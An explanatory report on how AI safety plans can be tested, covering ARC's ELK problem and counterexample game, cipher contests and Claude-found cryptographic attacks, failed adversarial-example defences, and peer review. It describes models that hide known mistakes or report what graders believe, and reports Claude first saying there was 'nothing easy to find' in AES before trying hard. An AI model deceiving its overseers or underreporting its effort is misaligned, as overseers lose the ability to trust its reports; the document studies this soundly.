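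ARC was also surprised by how similar the entries were. Most explored approaches it had already considered. The prize list credits fifteen individuals and a team of three with versions of the same idea, which was to make the reporter useful to another AI system. So having many entries did not mean that people had searched widely, and the same may be true of breakers. If twenty reviewers look for flaws in a plan and all think of the same three, they have searched little more widely than one reviewer could alone.

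Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, although its researchers had already spent months on the problem. That made asking outsiders worthwhile, even if most of them repeated what ARC knew.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Nobody had solved ELK by mid-2026. When ARC published the problem, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case was possible. In April 2022 his colleague Mark Xu, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of a full solution at about a third.

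The clearest progress has been in finding counterexamples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that covers a whole class of proposals. Suppose trainers give feedback only on what a system does, and cannot favour one system over another if both score perfectly in training. If the grader is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, the training may produce a system that says what the grader would believe instead of what the system itself believes. If the grader makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that scores as well as possible will be dishonest.

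The theorem proves only that a dishonest system is possible with the perfect grader, not that one is likely. But it assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, while ARC's counterexamples all rely on a mismatch between human concepts and the system's. Friedl and colleagues have therefore shown that the problem remains even without that mismatch. They offer no solution, but suggest using evidence about what happens inside a system to guide its training. ARC told contestants in 2022 that better data alone would probably not be enough. It now works on formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, and *returning to arc*, a note by its returning executive director, describes using such explanations to detect and correct misaligned systems.

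*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system only to estimate how probable statements are, and never rewarding it for what its answers cause. Before training, a program would rewrite most texts so that "the diamond is safe" becomes "someone claimed that the diamond is safe". The system would then treat human beliefs as evidence to explain rather than facts to repeat. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They specify what the rewriting program must achieve but do not supply one, so someone looking for counterexamples would probably start there.

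### What surviving the search proves

The game's main advantage is speed. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. The game also suits a field with no authority to check plans, because readers can often tell whether a specific counterexample defeats a plan even when they can't judge whether the plan is sound.

But people stop searching when they run out of ideas, and the plan may still have many flaws. If a plan's author spends an afternoon looking for flaws and finds none, that is almost no evidence that the plan is sound, since authors repair every flaw they can see before they present a plan. The evidence is stronger if several people who think differently have spent months searching and have broken similar plans before. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says the best result would be some convincing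 arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. He does not expect the method to yield a proof of safety, and he expects that experiments could still reveal problems nobody had imagined.

### Should an unlikely failure be enough to reject a plan?

ARC uses a worst-case standard and rejects a proposal if it fails in any possible world, however unlikely. Engineers usually ask instead whether a failure is likely enough to matter.

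Christiano and colleagues' main argument for the stricter standard is that a method that works on today's AI systems may stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning and no time to invent another. A method that works in every case would not depend on guesses about what future systems will be like. The standard also makes research quicker, because the breaker can use a simple imaginary system instead of studying a complicated real one. Christiano accepts that real neural networks will not be so simple, but he expects them to do some of the same kinds of reasoning, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

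Astral Codex Ten concedes that many of ARC's objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". A builder who has to answer all of them may keep adding complicated parts and end up far from a usable plan. A simple plan that would probably have worked gets no further attention, even if an experiment could show whether the feared failure ever happens. Many people also told Christiano that his task was impossible, and he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

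A worst-case standard can also miss dangers, because both players in the game accept the same set-up. Astral Codex Ten quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that an AI system's abilities might suddenly jump and that the system might then start thinking in concepts its reporter cannot interpret. Soares thinks ARC's approach rules out this problem by assuming that systems will improve mainly through gradual training.

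How much a rejection means depends on the standard used. This table uses invented rejection rates for 1,000 hypothetical plans, of which 20 are sound.

| What the breaker may use | Sound plans rejected | Unsound plans rejected | Chance that a surviving plan is sound | Chance that a rejected plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible failure | 14 of 20 | 931 of 980 | 11% | 1.5% |
| Only realistic failures under the plan's conditions | 2 of 20 | 784 of 980 | 8% | 0.3% |

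Before the search for counterexamples, each plan had a 2 per cent chance of being sound. A far-fetched counterexample hardly lowers that estimate, because it would defeat most sound plans too. A realistic one lowers it to about an eighth of that. So a funder can reasonably treat a far-fetched failure as weak evidence, while a theorist can reasonably drop the plan and look for a better one. Christiano and colleagues would use many of the ideas they rejected if they had to make a best guess today.

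It can be hard to tell which failures are far-fetched. A system that earns points for good-looking videos is in effect searching for anything that produces them, even a photo taped over the camera. *Prizes for ELK proposals* advises breakers to look for cases where "you get what you train for". If the bad behaviour would score higher than the good behaviour, training pushes the system towards it, and the failure is more likely than it sounds. If the two score equally, the outcome depends on details of the training that may be hard to predict. A failure that would lower the score is a weak counterexample unless something else explains why it would happen.

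The harm a failure would cause matters too. A one-in-a-thousand failure may be acceptable in a system that people can switch off and repair, but not in one that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails. In either case, the builder can answer an unlikely counterexample by stating its probability as an assumption of the plan, which others can question or test.

### Two rounds with the admission penalty

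In the first round, the builder proposes the admission penalty with its author's earlier repair, a deduction of q points for each false admission.

The breaker imagines graders who check medical answers against a textbook that gives the wrong dose for a rare drug. The model has learned the right dose from newer research, and gives it when someone asks about that research. But on the training question it gives the textbook dose and lists no mistake. This meets ARC's three conditions, since the model understands the question, gives the wrong dose and knows the right one. This answer also gets the best score. An honest model that listed the dose as a mistake would lose q points, because the grader would call the admission false. The earlier algebra didn't cover this case because it assumed that graders accept every true admission.

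The builder can't claim that textbooks are always right, so the plan has to change. Suppose that specialists with plenty of time mark one answer in twenty, and the model cannot tell which. They deduct P points for a mistake that is missing from the list. If only specialists would recognise a mistake, leaving it out costs the model P/20 points on average. Listing it costs 19q/20, because the ordinary graders mark the other nineteen answers in twenty and treat the admission as false. A model that is sure of the mistake therefore does better by listing it when

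P > 19q

With P set at 20q, honesty about the dose becomes the better choice, and the first counterexample no longer works.

In the second round, the breaker imagines that two common drugs slowly damage the liver when taken together, and that no specialist knows this. The model has learned the pattern from patient records and correctly predicts the blood tests of people who take both. But when a doctor asks for a treatment, it recommends both drugs and lists no mistake, because it learned in training to list whatever specialists would call a mistake. The specialists were right about every training question, so a model with this habit scored exactly as well as an honest one.

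Better specialists would not remove the problem. As long as they would still miss some mistakes, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers the case, and the breaker can tell the same story again. The builder could argue that training is much more likely to produce the honest habit, but would need evidence from experiments. Or the builder could narrow the plan to mistakes that users miss and specialists could find. A hospital might still want that narrower plan, and neither counterexample defeats it. To keep the claim about mistakes that nobody can find, the builder would need a way to favour honesty that does not depend on marking the model's answers, such as using evidence about what happens inside the model.

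## What happened when new defences were attacked in practice

Reviewing a plan on paper finds only the failures that somebody imagines. Once the plan exists as a working program or a trained model, people can also test it by trying to make it fail, which is called adversarial testing. Cryptographers have depended on this for decades because they also lack a final authority. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable, so people trust a cipher mainly because many capable attackers have tried and failed to break it.

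### The open contest

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for a new cipher to protect government data. Cryptographers from any country could enter, but they had to publish their whole design. In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 designs and invited everyone, including rival entrants, to attack them.

*Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) describes the results of the first eight months. NIST received 28 research papers and 56 sets of public comments. Attackers reported major weaknesses in five designs and lesser ones in four others. A group that included designers of two rival entries found the attack on MAGENTA, one of the five. NIST confirmed three of the major findings itself and chose five finalists in which nobody had found a significant weakness. After another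 round of attacks, it picked Rijndael from the finalists and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

Attackers reported partial successes too. A cipher like AES scrambles data in repeated rounds. Versions with fewer rounds are easier to break, so attackers start with those and work up. If a cipher needs 10 rounds to be secure and has 12, NIST calls the difference a security margin of 20 per cent. Serpent, another finalist, had twice as many rounds as its designers thought necessary, which made it slow. These margins are only estimates, but they show how close attackers have come.

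NIST said that choosing a design as a finalist was not an endorsement of its security. It also found that it could not rank all 15 designs numerically, partly because some had received no comments on their security.

### Rainbow and SIKE

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods people now use to set up secure connections and sign documents online. No such computer exists yet, but in 2016 NIST began a second contest, for "post-quantum" methods that would withstand one. Researchers submitted 82 candidates, according to *The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography in 2026*, and NIST accepted 69 of them as complete. It chose four in July 2022 and a fifth, HQC, in March 2025.

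In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered several designs himself, counted how many of the 69 designs entered in the contest had been broken. He called a design broken if its smallest proposed version turned out to be weaker than the contest required. By 2023, attackers had broken 33, including 12 of the 48 that were still unbroken at the end of the first round.

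Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature method first published in 2005, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, advanced to a fourth round that July, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it before the end of the month. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a laptop could break SIKE completely in an hour.

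The attack on SIKE used mathematics from the 1990s and 2000s. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, told Ars Technica that people could have noticed it at any time. The specialists who had studied SIKE for years did not know this mathematics was relevant to it.

The contest worked in both cases, since researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE before NIST had made either design a standard. But each had survived more than four years of public attack, and few safety plans have ever been tested that way for so long. If NIST had rushed its decision and stopped in 2021, it could have chosen a design that a laptop would break a year later.

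### How the survivors stand in 2026

AES has lasted well, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The version with the shortest key has ten rounds, and attacks already reached seven of them when NIST chose the cipher in 2000. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had made the best seven-round attack of one kind 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical and doesn't go beyond seven rounds.

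The post-quantum designs are younger. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page last updated in June 2026, lists three standards published in August 2024 and a fourth in preparation. The most widely used is ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that it protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

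On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack the type of mathematical problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature standard. A panel of cryptographers had seen the result two weeks earlier. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, many more than known attacks need. The panel is still concerned, because the result means that larger versions of these problems may gain security more slowly than cryptographers had believed, and it expects others to improve the attack. It recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot defeat them all. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards.

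HAWK, a candidate in a NIST contest for signature methods, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude then found an attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected effort to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, and they withdrew it.

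The newest finding is the hardest to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither they nor the US government has named the affected methods or disclosed whether the flaws break or only weaken them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*. There may be good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' word.

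HAWK's two years of review were evidence of its security, but only against the attackers of the time. When attackers become much more capable, a record of surviving earlier ones loses some of its value, and people have to repeat the test.

### Unclaimed prizes and unexamined designs

Schneier (1998) argued in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product proves very little about its security. A company that cannot get experts to spend years attacking its product may offer such a prize instead, and advertise the product as secure when nobody wins.

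One of his objections is that the contest rules usually favour the company. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published a scrambled file and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly, and everyone agrees that it was badly flawed. Real attackers may have much more to work with than one file, and they can report a weakness even if it doesn't let them read a message.

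No one knows who tried, either. The entrants may all have had the same few ideas, as many did in the ELK contest, and perhaps none of them was good at breaking ciphers.

The prize money is also worth less than it appears. Schneier valued a competent attacker's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, and only for the first attacker to succeed. Skilled people did better by taking paid work or attacking something that would earn them a publication.

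In a later example, Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a deliberately small version of SIKE. The prize was still unclaimed in July 2022, when Castryck and Decru's program broke that version in about six minutes. AI systems may change the cost of finding attacks, given that $100,000 of computing was enough to find the one on HAWK. Even so, an unclaimed prize is informative only if people know that someone has seriously tried to win it.

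Schneier does approve of some contests. He and the other designers of Twofish, an AES finalist, offered $10,000 for the best outside criticism of their cipher. They published the complete design and did not define in advance what kind of result would win. A partial weakness could therefore win, and the designers would learn something even if nobody broke the cipher.

Many weak designs never face an attack. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training who wanted his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day and the second in two days. The client repaired it each time, and was happy when the fourth version survived the 40 hours of analysis in the contract.

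Schneier thought the client was, in a way, worse off than before. Any competent cryptographer could have seen that the first version was bad. The fourth version had no obvious flaw and came with a written analysis by professionals, so unless it was used in an important product, probably nobody would study it closely enough to find the remaining flaws. A few rounds of comments from colleagues can likewise remove a safety plan's obvious flaws and leave others that nobody looks hard enough to find.

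By 2023, according to Bernstein's count, attackers had broken 10 of the 28 submissions (36 per cent) that NIST took into the second round of its post-quantum contest, compared with 25 per cent of all the designs that finished the first round unbroken. The rate is more likely higher because people kept attacking the designs still in the contest and lost interest in the rest than because NIST chose badly. Some of the discarded designs may therefore look unbroken only because nobody has examined them.

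### Defences for image classifiers

Machine learning researchers had to relearn much of this. An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. Over the next few years many teams published defences that worked in their own tests.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten methods for spotting altered pictures, and all ten failed. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then studied nine defences accepted at a leading conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues looked at thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

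| Study | Defences examined | Result | Why the original tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | All failed | Most tests used pictures altered by someone who did not know about the detector. Some used only simple images of handwritten digits. |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 failed completely, 1 partly | The defence stopped the usual testing tools from working, but the misleading pictures still existed. |
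| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All failed | The authors had tried to fit their tests to the defence, but the tests were incomplete or missed its weakest part. |

Altogether, 30 of the 32 defences gave less protection than their authors had reported, and most gave far less. This is not a failure rate for the whole field, partly because Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen as good teaching examples. But all 32 had passed their authors' own tests, so passing such a test was almost no evidence that a defence worked.

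The middle row of the table describes an easy mistake. A team runs the standard test, finds no misleading pictures, and concludes that there are none. But a faulty test would also find none, so the team needed to check that its test could find a misleading picture when there was one.

By 2020 the advice to test a defence against people who know how it works was well known in the field. Most of the thirteen teams had tried to follow it, but they still missed the flaws. One likely reason is that a team that has spent a year building a defence wants the attack to fail, and stops improving the attack when it does. This is the problem Schneier's law describes, and it affected these teams even though they knew about it and were trying to avoid it.

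The two defences that held up in 2018 both trained the classifier on altered pictures, and their authors had made modest claims for them. With the stronger one, the classifier still misread just over half of the altered photographs, as its authors had reported. Later studies of language models have also found that published defences often fail once skilled testers adapt to them.

### What makes an attack informative

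An attack tests a plan only if it would probably succeed against an unsound one. The histories of ciphers and classifiers suggest four conditions for this.

The attackers should know the design. Schneier lists six systems that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked, including the cipher that protected DVDs. Some had been in wide use for years. The flaws were already there, but secrecy had put off the researchers who would have reported them. A safety plan's author should therefore give the attackers everything, including the list of assumptions and any earlier versions that failed.

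Attackers should also gain something if they succeed. In the AES contest, cryptographers who broke a rival's design could publish a paper and improve their own entry's chances. A colleague who finds a fatal flaw in a friend's safety plan may gain nothing and face an awkward conversation. Paying attackers can help if the plan's author pays for hours worked as well as results, and lets someone else decide whether an attack succeeded.

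The time needed to test a plan depends on the plan, but 40 hours is clearly too little for a cipher. Effort matters as much as elapsed time, because a plan can be online for five years without anyone reading it carefully. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's November result asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much work they had put into each. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an unbroken system has withstood thousands of hours of attack or none.

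The attackers should differ from the author, and preferably from one another. The attack that broke SIKE used mathematics that its designers had not thought relevant. Differences can matter even among copies of one AI model. When Claude worked on HAWK, one copy rejected an idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and it became the attack.

Attackers who share the author's belief that a defence is strong may hardly try to break it. At first Claude would not look for a better attack on AES, and reported that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It found one only after a researcher had told it several times to look for something new. If the researcher had accepted the first report, AES would have seemed to survive another attack, although Claude had barely tried.

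The admission penalty's author could meet these conditions fairly cheaply, for example by paying six outside specialists for three months and giving them the trained model, the scoring formula and the training questions. Two would be doctors, two would be engineers and two would have broken other people's training methods before. They would earn a bonus for finding a type of question on which the model lists fewer than 90 per cent of its mistakes, the threshold the author set in advance. An independent doctor or engineer would mark the answers.

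A colleague could also test whether the specialists can find faults by training a few models to hide certain ones and mixing these models in with the real one. If the specialists miss most of the planted faults, their failure to find any in the real model is little evidence that it has none.

### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

A broken cipher is usually easy to recognise, because other people can pick a secret key, run the claimed attack and see whether it recovers the key. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) reports that an independent cryptographer confirmed the HAWK result about five hours after its publication, and that the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning. The designers had known of the attack since June, but a stranger could have checked it without trusting anyone.

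It takes longer to recognise that an attack is correct when nobody can run it. Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on seven-round AES, which needs far too much computation to carry out. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

Many safety plans could fail without anyone recognising it. If the admission penalty fails on a question that specialists can mark, the testers can show anyone the wrong answer and the missing admission. But no tester could collect a bonus for a mistake that nobody can detect, so even a perfect team of attackers would provide no evidence about that part of the author's claim.

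A cipher also stays the same. AES has not changed since NIST published it in 2001, so all past attempts to break it are still evidence about its security. But developers replace AI models every few months, and an attack that failed on one model may succeed on the next. Whoever proposed the admission penalty would have to repeat much of the testing each time, or explain why the old results still apply.

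Cryptographers can usually wait. A government that doubts a new cipher can keep using the old one for another five years, and Schneier's standard advice is to choose a design that many people have already analysed. That advice doesn't help when a danger is new and so is every plan for dealing with it. People may then have to choose among plans that have been attacked for only a few weeks, or go without the technology until one of the plans has been attacked for longer.

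The people who test a defence may be poor stand-ins for the attackers it will face. Academic cryptographers are a reasonable stand-in for the intelligence agencies and criminals that cipher designers worry about. But a plan to control an AI system more capable than people has to work against that system, and nobody can hire a tester who is equally capable and certain to report what they find. HAWK is a mild warning, because two years of work by human experts turned out to be a poor substitute for 60 hours of work by Claude.

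## What peer review can establish, and how to choose reviewers

In peer review, an editor, funder or conference sends work to a few specialists, who comment on it and usually recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers need only the written plan, whereas attackers need a working program or a trained model. Experiments on how often reviewers agree and how many errors they catch suggest that acceptance is a fairly weak sign that the work is right, although outsiders often rely on it.

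### What a reviewer can judge

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, says its reviewers separately judge a paper's correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence supports the main claims, and its significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The organisers call significance entirely subjective and correctness mostly objective, though checking correctness can take a huge amount of work.

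Someone judging a safety plan also wants to know whether it will prevent the harm. When a paper describes a finished experiment, a reviewer can check whether the data support the conclusion, but an untested plan has no such data.

A competent reviewer of the admission penalty could find faults in the document, such as algebra that assumes graders accept every true admission or a part of step 4 that has no test. They could also notice that someone proposed a similar method in 2022. But they can only predict whether a trained model will admit mistakes that nobody can detect, and they have no more experience of that than the author does. A recommendation to accept usually means that the reviewer found no serious error and thinks the idea deserves attention, but a hospital could easily take it to mean that the plan works.

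### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

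| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row comes from a calculation. If two committees each accept a share p of the papers at random, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 per cent on average, which gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

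Acceptance still carried some information. In 2021 a paper that one committee accepted was about three times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by the other. Many disagreements were also mild. When the organisers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48 per cent of the responses described the paper as borderline, and only 7 per cent said the other committee had been right.

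Some disagreements were more worrying. In some, one committee had found a wrong proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In 24 cases each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 of the 882 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder who can support one plan in thirty should therefore be wary of choosing by marks alone.

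After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' marks came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also compared the marks with the papers' citations seven years later. Marks had no significant correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but higher marks went with more citations among 680 rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

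Citations measure influence, and a paper can be influential and wrong. Conference reviewers have to judge importance as well as correctness, so they may disagree less about correctness than these figures suggest. But agreement would not show that reviewers had judged well, because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references.

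### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding known errors to a paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, added eight errors to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average the reviewers commented on two of the errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Knowing who had written the paper did not affect how many errors reviewers found, and neither did having to sign their reports.

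Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the exercise with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. The average number of major errors found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on academic publishing. Some of the reviewers had been trained, but it helped very little. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

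These counts may understate what the reviewers could do. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors has enough reason to reject a paper and may stop reading closely. Medical journal reviewers are also usually busy and unpaid.

More reviewers find more errors, but the gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer finds 2.58 of nine errors on average. If all nine are equally easy to spot and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers should find an average of 5.7 between them. Now suppose each reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of spotting each of three easy errors and an 8 per cent chance of spotting each of six hard ones. Each reviewer still finds 2.58 on average, but three together find only 4.2, because they mostly find the same easy errors.

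The same numbers give a rough likelihood ratio for a clean review, if we assume that sound plans always pass and each unsound plan has one fatal flaw. If each reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of seeing the flaw, three independent reviewers all miss it 36 per cent of the time, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A pass would then raise the chance that the plan is sound from 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the flaw is hard to find, all three miss it 78 per cent of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.3 and the chance stays below 3 per cent. When an author has already repaired every obvious flaw, those that remain are mostly hard ones.

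### Low marks for new ideas

Reviewers may also mark a plan down because it is unusual. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score 15 randomly assigned research proposals. They measured a proposal's novelty by looking for combinations of medical keywords that had not appeared together in earlier papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because specialists see more of what could go wrong.

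Many novel proposals probably are worse, so the low scores were not necessarily mistakes. But in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found some evidence that novel work is undervalued. They called a paper novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and gather citations slowly at first, but over the long run they were more likely to be among the most cited. Their citation counts also varied more, and many had little influence.

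The study covered only papers that some journal had accepted, and it measured how often they were cited, not whether they were correct. Even so, the two studies suggest that a low score for an unusual plan is weak evidence against it. A funder learns more by asking the reviewer for a specific objection.

### Where people review AI safety work

Much of the discussion of AI alignment has taken place online for years. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, officially launched in October 2018. Its founders, quoted on the EA Forum, wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal, but the internet had made a forum possible.

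An author who posts on a forum can get a useful objection within hours, but nobody has to read the post. The founders of the new Alignment Journal describe feedback on such research as extremely uneven and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to fix this. In 2025 its founders tested some of their ideas on the proceedings of the ODYSSEY conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a short public summary of a paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Readers learn much more from this summary than from the word "accepted". For the journal, the founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In 2026 the journal began inviting selected authors to submit, with plans to open to everyone in October. Researchers can volunteer to review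 a particular paper.

The journal would probably reject a paper that reported only good test results for the admission penalty. Its editors decline "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance" without review. They want claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or an argument precise enough to be proved wrong. They also welcome counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation. The algebra for step 1 and the story about the two drugs might therefore interest them more than the test scores. When deciding what the journal should cover, its managing editor, Jess Riedel, asks whether reviewers could meaningfully improve a given kind of work.

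The reviewer abstracts will accompany only accepted papers. When reviewers find a fatal flaw, the author learns about it, but the next person with the same idea may not unless a reviewer posts the objection elsewhere.

Companies have also begun to seek outside reviews of their claims about risk, although most arguments that an AI system is safe still get no formal review. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. METR agreed with the company about the level of risk but doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence. Such a reviewer can see material that conference reviewers would not. But the company chooses the reviewer and controls access to most of the evidence, so readers need to know what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

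### Navaie's pilot and proposed code

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication by another team, an outside audit, or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

With so few papers, the true share could be well above zero. Navaie gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 27.8 per cent, using a method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For a sample of n papers with no successes, the formula is

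upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

and with n = 10 this is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8 per cent. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

The formula allows for chance but not for other problems. Navaie classified all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. The count also depends on what each paper cites, and a paper can't cite a replication published a year later. The pilot therefore shows that these papers appeared without outside verification, but some may have been verified later. A larger study is under way, with two people classifying each of at least 30 papers.

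In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles, including independent verification. The published averages for independent verification are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four research areas, which suggests partial verification, although Navaie writes that it was near zero in every area. The eight papers were not a random sample.

Navaie proposes a code for alignment research that asks for more evidence when more depends on a claim. Someone exploring an idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, list the main uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. The admission penalty's author claims to prevent serious harm, and the code asks the following of anyone who claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures:

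- an independent replication, or a serious attempt by outsiders to break the result
- a report on adversarial testing that states what the attackers could do and what counted as success
- a register of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures
- release of the materials, or a documented reason for showing them only to vetted people.

A claim used to justify deployment would have to meet all eight principles, which also cover matters such as funding, negative results and long-term data storage. A lottery would decide which of the more serious claims get an independent check, to discourage authors from merely ticking boxes. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for such work.

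Navaie says the code would make claims about safety easier to inspect and challenge, but would not certify that any system is safe. The code has had little testing. A second person scored three of the eight audited papers and gave the same score in 83 per cent of cases, so people can apply the scoring fairly consistently. Later studies would need to test whether papers that score well are right more often.

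### When authors may not understand their own papers

Reviewers usually assume that the author understands the work and can answer questions about it. AI has made that assumption unsafe in theoretical computer science. *Explaining the New Policies* describes the 2027 rule changes at STOC, one of the field's leading conferences. The organisers say AI tools now make it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

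Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors take responsibility for their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC requires authors to disclose substantial use.

The most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, requires a video in which an author appears on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. The production can be basic, but the presentation can't be AI-generated. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

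That means STOC could reject a correct proof. The organisers accept this because a conference is also a place for researchers to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use there. They describe the rules as experiments and plan to keep the ones that work.

Authors may submit only one paper to ICLR if none of them is qualified to review for the conference. About 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these before full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though they say many were excellent. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, similarly allows fewer submissions from people who have never had a paper accepted at a major conference.

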